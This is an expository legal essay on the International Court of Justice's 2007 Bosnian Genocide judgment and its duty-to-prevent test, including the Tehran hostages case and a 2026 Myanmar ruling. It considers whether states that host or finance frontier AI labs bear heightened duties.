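# The Duty to Prevent in the Bosnian Genocide Judgment and State Influence over Frontier AI Labs

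## How a state can be responsible for what others do

States that join the 1948 Genocide Convention accept a duty to prevent genocide by others as well as a duty not to commit it themselves. The leading judgment on the duty to prevent comes from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that decides disputes between states. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, but had broken the Convention by failing to use its influence over the Bosnian Serbs who did. This was the first case that one state had brought against another under the Convention, according to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007).

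The judges held that what a state must do depends on its influence over the people who may do the harm. That idea could apply in other settings, including artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies now build the most capable AI systems, and some governments have much more influence over them than others, because the companies are on their territory or take their money. Whether these governments therefore have greater duties than others is disputed, and the answer depends on older rules about when a state is responsible for what other people do.

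### Attribution and failure to prevent

A state is responsible for its own conduct. The standard text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works on codifying international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes omissions, so a state can commit a wrongful act by failing to do something it was obliged to do.

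An act is attributed to a state when it legally counts as the state's own. The acts of state organs, such as the army, the police, the courts and the legislature, always count (Article 4). The acts of private people count if they are in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or if the state later acknowledges and adopts the acts as its own (Article 11). A few rarer cases also count, such as the acts of private bodies that exercise public powers by law. In all other cases, private conduct is not attributed to the state, and the only question is whether the state should have stopped it.

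The seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran shows that the two questions can have different answers. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the embassy in about three hours and took the staff hostage, while no police officer, soldier or official tried to stop them. The United States sued Iran. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice first considered whether the attack was Iran's own act and found that it was not. The militants had no official status, and the evidence did not establish that any competent organ of the state had instructed them to carry out this particular operation. A few days earlier Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had urged students to expand their attacks against the United States, but the Court thought it would go too far to treat this general appeal as an order to invade an embassy. It also found that his reported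 congratulations on the evening of the attack did not change the attack's independent character.

Iran still lost the case, because it had failed to stop the militants. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a government that hosts an embassy must take "all appropriate steps" to protect it from intruders. The Court found that the Iranian authorities knew of this duty, knew from the embassy's appeals that it urgently needed help, had the means to help, and did nothing. It based its finding about the means on what Iran had done on other occasions. In February 1979 a detachment of Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the ambassador after an earlier attack. On 1 November the police had protected the building from a large crowd. Two days after the embassy fell, Khomeini told the militants who had occupied the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah to leave.

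So for the first days Iran was responsible for its own inaction and not for the attack. On 17 November, Khomeini decreed that the premises and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. The Court held that by approving the occupation and deciding to prolong it, the Iranian authorities had turned it into an act of the state and the militants into the state's agents. Article 11 of the Commission's text covers the same situation.

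Tehran was an easy case in one respect, because the embassy stood in the capital, within reach of the Iranian police. Attribution is much harder to argue when a state pays and arms a group that operates across a border. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a claimant must then show either that the group depended so completely on the state that it was merely the state's instrument, or that the state gave instructions for, or had "effective control" over, each operation in which the violations occurred. General control over the group's activities does not suffice. Both thresholds are high, so a state can pay a group's officers and supply its weapons without the group's crimes being attributed to it. The duty to prevent still applies in such cases.

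### Effort and result

Some obligations require a state to secure a result. If a state's soldiers commit genocide, the state has committed it, even if the soldiers exceeded their authority or disobeyed orders (Article 7 of the International Law Commission text). Other obligations require only that the state make an effort. The Vienna Convention contains both kinds in a single article. The receiving state's agents must never enter an embassy without consent, but the state need only take appropriate steps to protect the embassy against other intruders. If the Iranian police had responded promptly on 4 November and been overpowered, the embassy would still have fallen, but Iran would have had a serious defence.

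The International Court of Justice described the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation "of conduct and not one of result", under which states must use all the means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide so far as possible. A state is not responsible merely because the genocide happened. International lawyers call this kind of standard due diligence. The means reasonably available differ from one state to another, and most of the argument about influence depends on this difference.

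Under Article 14 of the Commission's text, however, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs. The Court took the same position in 2007, holding that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent a genocide only if someone actually committed one. A government that does nothing while a serious risk builds up therefore neglects its duty, but incurs no responsibility if the harm never occurs.

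Under this kind of responsibility, which is not criminal, a state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury that the conduct caused. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or, where neither fits, giving "satisfaction", such as a formal acknowledgement of the breach.

### The Genocide Convention

In Article I of the Convention, the parties confirm that genocide is "a crime under international law which they undertake to prevent and to ...". In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice treated the undertaking to prevent as an obligation in its own right. It rejected the reading that Article I merely introduces the later articles and so requires states only to pass laws against genocide and to prosecute or extradite offenders. The Court also inferred from Article I that states must not commit genocide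 themselves, which the Convention does not expressly state. It reasoned that it would be paradoxical to oblige states to prevent genocide by others while leaving them free to commit it through their own organs.

They also found that the text does not limit the duty to a state's own territory. The duty applies wherever a state is acting, or is able to act, in ways suited to meeting it. This differs from Iran's duty to protect the embassy, which Iran owed because it was the host government.

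Article II defines the crime, and narrowly. It lists five kinds of act:

- killing members of a group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically;
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within it;
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

Any of these is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. Choosing victims because they belong to the group is not enough. Driving a group out of a region is not in itself genocide, however brutal the expulsion. If the perpetrator targets only part of a group, that part must be substantial. The International Court of Justice reasoned that the Convention's purpose is to protect groups from destruction, so the part must be significant enough for its loss to affect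 the whole group. The perpetrator may still intend the destruction only within a limited area.

Under Article IX, any party to a dispute about the interpretation, application or fulfilment of the Convention can bring it before the Court. Bosnia and Herzegovina relied on this clause when it filed its case in March 1993, more than two years before Srebrenica. Because the clause was the Court's only basis for hearing the case, the judges could not rule on war crimes or crimes against humanity, even where the evidence suggested that such crimes had occurred. They could find a state responsible for genocide without a criminal court first convicting an individual, but they required "fully conclusive" evidence that the state had committed it. For a failure to prevent genocide, they required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the charge.

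### Bosnia and Srebrenica

In January 1992, as Yugoslavia broke up, Bosnian Serb leaders declared a state inside Bosnia and Herzegovina, later named Republika Srpska. It never gained international recognition, but it controlled a great deal of territory and had its own army, the VRS, under General Ratko Mladić. War followed until late 1995. Bosnian Serb forces besieged Sarajevo, where nearly 10,000 people died or went missing, according to a report by the Security Council's Commission of Experts cited by the International Court of Justice (2007). They also killed Bosnian Muslims on a large scale in villages and detention camps elsewhere. The government in Belgrade, then the capital of a federation of Serbia and Montenegro, gave Republika Srpska considerable military and financial support and paid the salaries of some VRS officers. According to the International Court of Justice's *The Court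 affirms that it has jurisdiction to deal with the case* (2007), there was little doubt that those who carried out the atrocities at Srebrenica relied at least partly on resources from this aid. Srebrenica was a town in eastern Bosnia and a United Nations "safe area" that held about forty thousand Bosnian Muslims, many of them refugees from the surrounding region. The VRS captured it in July 1995 and killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. The Court dated the intent to destroy the group to about 12 or 13 July, after the town had fallen, and did not find that intent proved for any other killings in the war. It concluded that members of the VRS Main Staff had made the decision without instructions from Belgrade, which is why the central question in the case against Serbia was whether it had failed to prevent the genocide. Montenegro had become independent in 2006, leaving Serbia as the only respondent.

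### Governments and AI companies

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A host state is a state where a lab is incorporated, has its staff or runs its main computing. One lab can have several host states. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and belongs to an American company, Alphabet. A financing state is a state that puts public money into a lab by buying shares, investing through a sovereign (state-owned) fund, giving grants or subsidies, or signing contracts. A state may both host and finance a lab, or it may finance a lab that it does not host.

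A lab is ordinarily a private company, and under the rules above its acts are not the acts of any government. An act of the lab would be attributed to a government that directed it or later adopted it as its own. A contract or a block of shares would not be enough alone, just as Belgrade's payment of VRS officers' salaries did not make them organs of its state. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that states can nonetheless incur responsibility when they develop or procure AI systems, if they fail to ensure that those systems comply with their international obligations. She writes about armed forces, but regards many of her arguments as relevant to how states use and regulate AI elsewhere. Under her approach, a state could be responsible before any harm occurred, whereas it can be held responsible for failing to prevent genocide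 only if genocide is committed.

The facts also differ. Belgrade had influence over the VRS, whose men did the killing, while a government with influence over a lab will often be at least one step further from the harm, because the lab makes a tool that somebody else might misuse.

Views differ on whether a government with more influence over a lab owes the world more care over what that lab does. One view is that it does, because under the 2007 judgment the effort required of a state depends on its influence, and a state that hosts or finances a lab can influence it in ways other states cannot. Another is that the judges were interpreting the undertaking in one treaty about one crime, so their test gives no state a heavier duty over AI in general. A third view bases the duty on territory and jurisdiction. That duty would bind a host state, because the lab operates under its laws, but a foreign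 government that had merely invested in the lab would have no special duty.

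## The 2007 judgment: the test and its application to Serbia

Arguments about host and financing states start from paragraphs 425 to 438 of the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, where the judges explained what the duty to prevent requires and why Serbia had breached it. They first asked whether the genocide was Serbia's own act, then whether Serbia was an accomplice, and only then whether it had tried to prevent the genocide. If they had answered yes to either of the first two questions, they would not have needed to ask the third, because a state that takes part in a genocide has not met its duty to prevent it.

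### Why the killings were not Serbia's own act

Bosnia argued that the VRS officers were officials of the Yugoslav state. The 30th Personnel Centre, a Yugoslav army office in Belgrade, handled the pay, promotions and pensions of some of them, and Mladić's promotion to colonel general on 24 June 1994 was also processed in Belgrade. Serbia answered that Republika Srpska had decided on the promotion and that Belgrade had only verified it for administrative purposes. The Court found no evidence that any of these officers belonged to the Yugoslav army under Yugoslav law. The president of Republika Srpska had appointed them to their commands, and they were subordinate to its political leaders. Without evidence to the contrary, the judges presumed that the officers took their orders from those leaders.

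Bosnia also argued that Republika Srpska and its army were in fact arms of the Yugoslav state, whatever their legal status. The Court tested this by asking whether they were completely dependent on Yugoslavia, a standard from its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over US support for the contras, a rebel force. The Court accepted that Republika Srpska could not have carried out its most important military operations without Belgrade's support, but found that it was not completely dependent. By July 1995 its leaders were disagreeing with Belgrade over strategy, which the judges took as evidence of limited but real independence.

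That left the possibility that Belgrade had directed or controlled the killings. Bosnia tried to lower this threshold. It argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, so the judges should look for control over the whole campaign rather than each operation. It also relied on the 1999 *Tadić* judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court that tried individuals. The Tribunal's appeal judges had held that "overall control" of an armed group was enough, and that Belgrade had such control over the Bosnian Serbs.

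The Court rejected both arguments. It held that the rules of attribution are the same for every kind of wrong unless there is a clearly stated special rule. It gave great weight to the Tribunal's findings of fact, but it did not follow the Tribunal on state responsibility, a question the Tribunal did not need to decide in trying individuals. It also objected that the looser test would make states responsible for the conduct of people who were not acting on their behalf.

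The Court found no proof that Belgrade had ordered or run the killings. A Dutch research institute had concluded in 2002 that Belgrade knew of the intended attack on Srebrenica, but had found no evidence that Yugoslav personnel helped to prepare the executions. A CIA study published the same year concluded that some Yugoslav units might have fought in the battle for the town, but that nothing implicated them in the massacres that followed. Bosnia showed a video of paramilitaries killing six Bosnian Muslims at Trnovo in July 1995. It said the killers belonged to a unit called the Scorpions, and it produced intercepted messages describing the unit as part of Serbia's interior ministry. The judges did not find this enough to show that the Scorpions were an organ of the state in mid-1995.

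Bosnia also pointed to a June 2005 declaration in which the government in Belgrade condemned the killings and those who had ordered them. The Court treated it as a political statement rather than an admission of responsibility.

The rest of Bosnia's evidence concerned the influence that Slobodan Milošević, then president of Serbia, had over the Bosnian Serb leaders. It included testimony by Lord Owen, a former peace negotiator, and the American general Wesley Clark. The Court held that evidence of influence could not prove direction or control, so it did not help Bosnia establish attribution, but it mattered much more under the duty to prevent.

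### Why complicity failed

A state that knowingly provides means that help others commit genocide is an accomplice, even if it does not control or instruct them. Article III of the Convention lists complicity as a separate ground, and the Court interpreted it in line with Article 16 of the Commission's text, the general rule on states that assist the wrongful acts of other states. Belgrade had given political, military and financial aid long before Srebrenica and continued to give it during the killings, so the claim depended on what Belgrade knew.

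The Court held that an accomplice must at least know that the people it is helping intend to destroy the group. It left open whether the accomplice must share that intent. A government that knows a massacre is coming, but not that its purpose is to destroy the group, is therefore not complicit in genocide. The VRS commanders decided to kill the men of Srebrenica only shortly before the killing started, and the killing took place mostly between 13 and 16 July. The complicity claim failed because Bosnia could not show conclusively that Belgrade knew of the decision when the commanders made it.

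Four judges voted against the finding that Serbia was not complicit in the genocide, more than against any other finding on Serbia's conduct. The facts certainly came close to complicity. Belgrade was supplying the army that did the killing while the killing was under way, and Serbia was not held complicit because of a gap in the proof about a few days in July.

### A separate duty with no territorial limit

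Serbia could still be responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, but only if prevention was a separate duty under the Convention. The Court found support for this in the Convention's 1948 drafting history. An early draft put the promise to prevent and punish genocide in the preamble, and Belgium proposed moving it into the body of the treaty to make it more effective. The Netherlands then suggested that states should prevent and punish genocide "in accordance with the following articles". Denmark objected that those last words weakened the article, and the Dutch delegate agreed to drop them. The Soviet Union proposed deleting the article altogether and lost by 36 votes to 8, with 5 abstentions. The Court concluded from the move out of the preamble and the removal of the Dutch phrase that Article I imposes duties beyond those in the articles that follow it.

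The Court also treated the duty to prevent as separate from the duty to punish. Punishing offenders is one of the best ways to deter others, but a state does not fulfil its duty to prevent genocide by prosecuting offenders afterwards. A state also cannot fulfil the duty simply by turning to the United Nations. Article VIII allows any party to ask United Nations bodies to act against genocide, but the Court held that states must still take what action they can after those bodies become involved, as long as they respect the United Nations Charter and those bodies' decisions.

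The Court stated in paragraph 183 that neither the duty not to commit genocide nor the duty to prevent it has a territorial limit, although some judges would have put one on the duty to prevent. The duty to try offenders is different, because Article VI expressly assigns trials to the courts of the state where the crime took place or to an international tribunal. The Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the Srebrenica killings, but not for failing to try the killers in its own courts, since the killings took place in Bosnia.

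If territory does not limit the duty, something else must determine how much each state owes. Otherwise every party to the Convention would owe the same effort against every genocide, whether it bordered the country concerned or had no dealings with it. Paragraph 183 refers to the later passage where the Court dealt with this problem.

### The capacity-to-influence test

The Court set out its test in paragraph 430, after saying that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, not every treaty that contains a duty to prevent. It first explained that the duty requires a state to try to prevent genocide but not to succeed, and then said what counts as a breach.

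A state is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and that might have contributed to preventing the genocide. The Court did not define "manifestly", but the word suggests that the failure must be plain, and that judges should not find a breach merely because they would have chosen a different diplomatic approach. The Court did not have to consider how good Serbia's efforts were, because it found that Serbia had made none.

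Whether a state has failed is a matter for assessment in each case, and the Court named one consideration above all: the state's capacity to influence effectively the people who are likely to commit genocide or are already committing it. It called this the first of various parameters but did not number any others. The capacity depends, among other things, on:

- the geographical distance between the state and the events;
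- the strength of the political links between the state's authorities and the main actors;
- the strength of links of every other kind between them.

The words "among other things" leave the list open. The Court did not say how much weight each factor carries, or whether strong links can make up for great distance. The relevant links are between a state's government and the people involved, so a state can have considerable influence in a country where it has no territory, troops or legal authority. Pay, weapons, credit and personal relations between leaders can create such links.

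A state's capacity to influence events also depends partly on its legal position, because every state may act only within the limits of international law. A powerful neighbour that could invade and stop a massacre need not do so if the invasion would be unlawful. This limit did not help Serbia much, because the most obvious source of its influence was its own aid to Republika Srpska, and a state does not ordinarily need permission to threaten to stop its own aid. United Nations bodies had repeatedly demanded that Belgrade end its military involvement in Bosnia.

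The duty to prevent increases with a state's influence. In discussing reparation, the Court said that the duty binds any party that can contribute "in any degree" to restraining a genocide. A distant state with few links may owe no more than a protest or a vote, while a state that arms the perpetrators owes much more. A state with more influence therefore has a heightened duty, although the words of Article I are the same for all.

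The Court held that a state cannot excuse its failure to act by proving that nothing it could have done would have stopped the killing. Such a claim is generally hard to prove and, more importantly, several states acting together might have achieved what one could not. If three governments each supply a third of an army's fuel, and the army can manage with two thirds, an embargo by one of them would make no difference, but a joint embargo could bring the army to a halt. If the excuse were allowed, none of the three would be in breach. Under the Court's rule, each state is answerable for its own share of a possible joint effort.

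The duty covers only measures that might contribute to prevention, however, and the Court also spoke of means "likely to have a deterrent effect" on the suspected perpetrators. This is consistent with its statement that the duty to act does not depend on the likelihood of success, because a measure can be likely to deter some of the people involved, or to make them hesitate, without being likely to avert the genocide. A state must still take such a measure.

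### When the duty begins

The duty to act begins when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. If the state then has means that are likely to deter the suspects, it must use them as far as the circumstances permit. Because the test includes what a state "should normally have learned", a government cannot escape the duty by ignoring its ambassadors' reports. The Court called it absurd to say that the duty starts only when the killing does, but it held that a state is responsible for a breach only if genocide follows.

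In paragraph 432 the Court explained how failing to prevent genocide differs from complicity in it. Complicity requires giving aid, whereas a state can breach the duty to prevent by failing to act. An accomplice must also know that genocide is about to happen or is under way. For a failure to prevent, it is enough that the state knew, or should have known, of a serious danger of genocide.

The same supply of ammunition can therefore have different legal consequences under complicity and the duty to prevent. A government that sends ammunition to an army without knowing of its genocidal plans is not complicit. But if it knows there is a serious danger of genocide, it must use what influence it has to prevent it, and threatening to stop the ammunition is an obvious way to do so. This difference proved decisive in Serbia's case, as the Court had expected it might.

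### Belgrade's links with the Bosnian Serb army

The army of Republika Srpska (VRS) came out of the old Yugoslav army. As the Yugoslav army withdrew from Bosnia in May 1992, it released its soldiers of Bosnian Serb origin to the VRS and transferred others into Bosnia to join the VRS. The United Nations Secretary-General reported in December 1992 that the soldiers left behind had kept their equipment and now made up the VRS.

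The two sides disagreed about how much Belgrade continued to support this army. Bosnia said that from 1993 the 30th Personnel Centre dealt with around 1,800 VRS officers. Serbia replied that the VRS had around 14,000 officers. If both figures are right, the Centre dealt with about one officer in eight.

Bosnia claimed that Belgrade met up to 90 per cent of the Bosnian Serb army's material needs. Its expert witness, the British general Sir Richard Dannatt, cited figures that Mladić had given to the Bosnian Serb assembly on 16 April 1995, three months before Srebrenica. Mladić said that 42.2 per cent of the army's infantry ammunition was inherited from the old Yugoslav army, and that the new Yugoslav army had supplied 47 per cent of requirements. Belgrade could no longer take back the inherited stock, but it could use its influence by stopping further supplies.

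Serbia generally denied arming the VRS and added that military aid between allies is common. Its witness Vladimir Lukić, prime minister of Republika Srpska until August 1994, said that the VRS had several suppliers and had mostly paid for what it received.

The parties had a similar dispute over money. Bosnia argued that the central bank in Belgrade created credit to cover the budget of Republika Srpska, which had almost no independent income. Serbia denied covering the deficit but did not show who had. It said that any financing consisted of loans to be repaid and that the recipients alone controlled how they spent it.

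The Court did not adopt any of these figures. It found that Belgrade had given Republika Srpska considerable military and financial support, and that withdrawing that support "would have greatly constrained the options" of the Bosnian Serb authorities (paragraph 241). This finding concerns influence in general, and the Court did not say that cutting supplies would have stopped the killings at Srebrenica.

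From this evidence the International Court of Justice concluded that Belgrade's influence over those who planned and carried out the genocide was unlike that of any other party to the Convention. It acknowledged that Belgrade's links with the Bosnian Serbs had been stronger in earlier years. The Bosnian Serbs' growing independence had helped Serbia avoid having the genocide attributed to it, but it did not excuse Serbia from the duty to prevent, because the links were still very close and the test for that duty does not require control.

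On 8 April 1993, less than three weeks after Bosnia filed its case, the Court had also ordered Belgrade to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide. In particular, Belgrade had to ensure that armed units it directed or supported, and any people subject to its "control, direction or influence", did not commit genocide. The Court reaffirmed the order on 13 September 1993. In 2007 the judges said the word "influence" showed that the order had covered people whose acts would not count as Belgrade's own.

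The orders created separate obligations, but the judges said they could not ignore the orders when assessing how Belgrade had carried out its duty under the Convention. More than two years before Srebrenica, the Court had told Belgrade by name to use its influence over the Bosnian Serbs. Few states will ever receive such an order, and a state without one could argue that less was expected of it.

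### What Belgrade knew and did in July 1995

The judges took much of the chronology from a report that the United Nations Secretary-General issued in 1999 on the fall of Srebrenica, and from the Tribunal's trials:

- On 2 July the VRS corps in the area ordered an attack to reduce the enclave to the town itself. The attack began on 6 July.
- About 7 July Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, met Milošević and Mladić at Dobanovci, a hunting lodge outside Belgrade.
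- On 9 July Radovan Karadžić, the president of Republika Srpska, agreed that his forces should take the town.
- Late on 10 July a United Nations official in Belgrade reported that he had seen Milošević, who had said not to expect much of him because the Bosnian Serbs did not listen to him.
- On 11 July the town fell. That afternoon Milošević telephoned Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative, and said that the Dutch peacekeepers in Serb-held areas had kept their weapons and could move freely, which was untrue.
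- On 12 July Bosnian Serb soldiers and police began to separate the men from their families. Buses arrived to take away the women, children and elderly, some of them from Serbia.
- On 14 July, with the mass killings under way, Bildt returned to Dobanovci.
- On 19 July Mladić signed an agreement to give the Red Cross access to the captured men by the next day. He did not honour it promptly, and Akashi wrote to Milošević and then telephoned him to press for it.

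The meeting of 14 July is the best documented of these contacts. Bildt pressed Milošević to arrange immediate access to Srebrenica for the United Nations refugee agency and to let the Red Cross register the prisoners. Milošević appeared to agree, but said that he did not control the matter and blamed Muslim attacks from the enclave for what had happened. Mladić, the commander of the VRS, arrived a few hours into the meeting. He readily accepted most of the demands about Srebrenica but resisted some about other places, until Milošević intervened and the two sides seemed to reach an agreement in principle. Milošević's intervention thus helped to bring Mladić to this apparent agreement on the same day that he denied having control.

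The Court held that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once the VRS had decided to occupy the enclave, which happened between 9 and 11 July 1995 according to the Tribunal's evidence. The Court had found that the intent to destroy the group formed only on about 12 or 13 July. A serious risk can therefore exist, and the duty to prevent can begin, before anyone has decided to commit genocide. The Court did not rely on earlier warnings, such as Karadžić's directive of March 1995, which called for making life in the enclave unbearable. It had read that document as a plan to drive people out, which is not in itself genocide.

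This left Belgrade about a week to act, from the decision to take the town to the end of the main killings on about 16 July. The Court's evidence of what Belgrade knew during that week was mostly indirect. Bildt's visit on 14 July shows that Milošević heard serious concern about the prisoners while some could still be saved, but it does not show what he knew before the killing began. For that, the judges relied on the general international alarm, Belgrade's awareness of the deep hatred between Serbs and Muslims around Srebrenica, and remarks Milošević had apparently made to Mladić.

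Those remarks came from General Clark, who testified before the Tribunal in December 2003 that during the 1995 peace negotiations he had asked Milošević how, with so much influence, he could have let Mladić kill all those people. According to Clark, Milošević replied that he had warned Mladić "not to do this, but he didn't listen". Milošević denied saying so. The Tribunal's trial judges relied on the testimony in June 2004, when they refused to acquit him at the midpoint of his trial. At that stage judges ask only whether the evidence could support a conviction, so the testimony carried less weight than a final finding would have.

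The remark could also help Serbia, because if Milošević did warn Mladić, he knew of the danger and did something about it. The International Court of Justice used the remark as evidence of knowledge but still found that Serbia had done nothing to prevent the massacres. It did not explain why a warning would not count as an initiative. One possible reason is that a private warning, given while the pay and supplies continued, fell so far short of what Belgrade could have done that it did not affect the finding. Another is that Serbia had not proved the warning took place, since Milošević himself denied having spoken of it.

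The Court found that Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative or any action to avert the atrocities. Serbia's leaders said that they were powerless, but the judges thought this hard to reconcile with the leaders' known influence over the VRS. The claimant normally has to prove its case, but once Serbia's influence and its knowledge of the risk were clear, this reasoning in effect required Serbia to show what it had done.

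The Court said that the authorities in Belgrade should have made the best efforts within their power, but it did not specify what steps they should have taken. Given its findings on pay and supplies, the most natural measure would have been to withdraw aid or threaten to. Milošević could also have pressed Mladić in person. Because Serbia had done nothing, the Court did not need to decide how much would have been enough.

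### The votes

The International Court of Justice published how each judge voted. The fifteen judges included two ad hoc judges, Ahmed Mahiou for Bosnia and Milenko Kreća for Serbia. Each party could choose one because neither had a judge of its nationality on the Court.

| Finding | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia did not commit genocide | 13 to 2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |
| Serbia did not conspire to commit genocide or incite it | 13 to 2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |
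| Serbia was not complicit in genocide | 11 to 4 | Al-Khasawneh, Keith, Bennouna, Mahiou |
| Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide | 12 to 3 | Tomka, Skotnikov, Kreća |
| Serbia breached its duty to punish by not handing over Mladić | 14 to 1 | Kreća |
| Serbia breached the orders of 1993 | 13 to 2 | Skotnikov, Kreća |
| Compensation is not appropriate for the failure to prevent or the breach of the orders | 13 to 2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |

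The majority on the duty to prevent included judges who disagreed about much else. Al-Khasawneh and Mahiou voted against the finding that Serbia had not committed genocide, while Ranjeva, Shi and Koroma voted that the Court had no jurisdiction over the case. Judge Tomka's votes are the most interesting for the scope of the duty, because he voted against finding a breach of the Convention but in favour of finding a breach of the 1993 orders, which had also required Serbia to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide.

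### Why Serbia did not have to pay

Bosnia asked for full compensation on the assumption that the Court would hold Serbia responsible for the genocide itself, so the judges had to work out what Serbia owed for the lesser breach. They started from the usual principle that reparation should, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the wrongful act. No one could undo the killings, so the question was whether Serbia should pay for the loss they caused.

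The Court had called the question of whether the genocide would have happened anyway irrelevant to finding a breach, but that question decided whether it could award compensation. Compensation required a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between Serbia's inaction and the harm (paragraph 462). The Court held that this link would exist only if it could conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. It could not conclude this because, although Serbia had significant means of influencing the Bosnian Serb leaders and should have used them, the evidence did not show that these means would have been enough in the circumstances of July 1995.

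The Court therefore gave Bosnia satisfaction in the form of a declaration that Serbia had breached its duty, following its 1949 precedent in the Corfu Channel case between the United Kingdom and Albania. It gave the same remedy for the breach of the 1993 orders, though Bosnia had asked for a symbolic sum. It also declined to require Serbia to guarantee that it would not repeat the wrong.

The Court was right to treat breach and compensation as separate questions. A state can neglect its duty without causing the harm, just as a lifeguard who never leaves his chair is at fault even if the swimmer could not have been saved. But the two standards are very far apart. Breach requires only that the measures the state failed to take might have contributed to prevention, while compensation requires that they would have prevented the genocide. The judges did not consider anything in between, such as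 partial compensation for the victims' lost chance of rescue.

This gap is widest in the situation that led the Court to reject futility as a defence, where only the combined efforts of several states could have prevented a genocide. Each state that did nothing is in breach. But because none could have averted the genocide alone, under the reasoning of paragraph 462 a claimant who sued them one at a time would struggle to obtain compensation from any of them.

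## How courts have used the test since, up to the Myanmar judgment of 2026

Between 2007 and 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not find any other state in breach of the duty to prevent genocide. One reason was its own rule that a state is responsible only if a genocide follows. This rule mattered in Croatia's case against Serbia, which Croatia accused of controlling forces that had committed genocide on Croatian territory between 1991 and 1995. AP's *Myanmar is the first state found responsible for genocide* reports that in 2015 the Court found that these forces had committed acts of the kind that the Convention lists, but did not find that they had intended to destroy a group. The Court therefore also rejected the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, without needing to ask what Belgrade had known or how much influence it had over Serb forces in Croatia.

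The Court abandoned this rule on 19 November 2026, when it gave judgment in The Gambia's case against Myanmar.

### Myanmar and the civilians beside its army

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people, about 815,000 of whom lived in northern Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, before August 2017. On 25 August 2017 an insurgent group attacked at least 30 security posts there, and Myanmar's forces began what they called clearance operations the same day. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court thought the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths but did not settle on a total. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

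The Gambia, a West African state with no direct stake in these events, sued Myanmar in November 2019. In 2022 the Court let the case proceed, reasoning that every party to the Convention has an interest in the others' compliance. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the judges then held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time the Court had held a state responsible for the crime itself. Myanmar did not dispute that the acts of its security forces were its own. The judges divided mainly over intent, which the majority inferred from the whole course of events, including hate speech that the military had spread through a network of Facebook accounts.

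In 2007 the ICJ said that if a state took part in a genocide, there would be no need to ask whether it had also failed to prevent it. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court nevertheless considered prevention (paragraphs 471 to 488), because civilians from other communities had attacked the Rohingya alongside soldiers and police.

Frulli (2026), in *Il caso Myanmar e il principio di prevenzione*, explains why these civilians needed separate treatment. The judges did not have enough evidence to attribute all of the civilians' acts to Myanmar, and they could not establish that the civilians intended to destroy the Rohingya. But the civilians' acts carried a serious risk of genocide, and the authorities had the means to intervene and did not use them. Myanmar was therefore responsible both for the genocide its forces committed and for failing to prevent the civilians' acts.

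According to Frulli, the Court did not find the individuals acting alongside Myanmar's forces guilty of genocide, and the new rule on prevention depends largely on the absence of that finding. Short accounts of the outcome can obscure this. Both Mail & Guardian and Aceris Law report that Myanmar failed to prevent genocide by these individuals, which suggests that the Court found them guilty.

The Gambia also claimed that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private people to commit genocide. The Court rejected this claim as unproven, but Myanmar was still responsible for not restraining civilians. The result resembles the first stage of the Tehran case, when Iran was responsible for failing to stop the militants but not for their attack.

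### Serious risk, influence and waiting

The 2007 test has changed little. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the Court confirmed that the duty to prevent is an independent obligation of due diligence, which begins when a state knows, or ought to know, of a serious risk of genocide. The judges again assessed the duty in light of the state's circumstances, including its capacity to influence the people concerned.

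Myanmar's influence was much easier to establish than Serbia's. The civilians were in Myanmar's territory, subject to its police and courts, and acting beside its soldiers. In the Serbian case, the judges had to infer influence from officers' pay, military supplies and meetings between leaders. The Myanmar case therefore confirms that the test applies to the state where the violence takes place, but gives little guidance on how a court should weigh distance against political or financial links.

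The Court also held that a state may not wait passively for a genocide to be completed before it acts. In 2007 it had already rejected the idea that the duty begins only once the killing starts. A government that waited for a judgment before assessing the risk would usually act years too late to protect anyone. The Court ruled on the Rohingya more than nine years after the clearance operations began, and in South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza, Israel's last written pleading is not due until May 2029.

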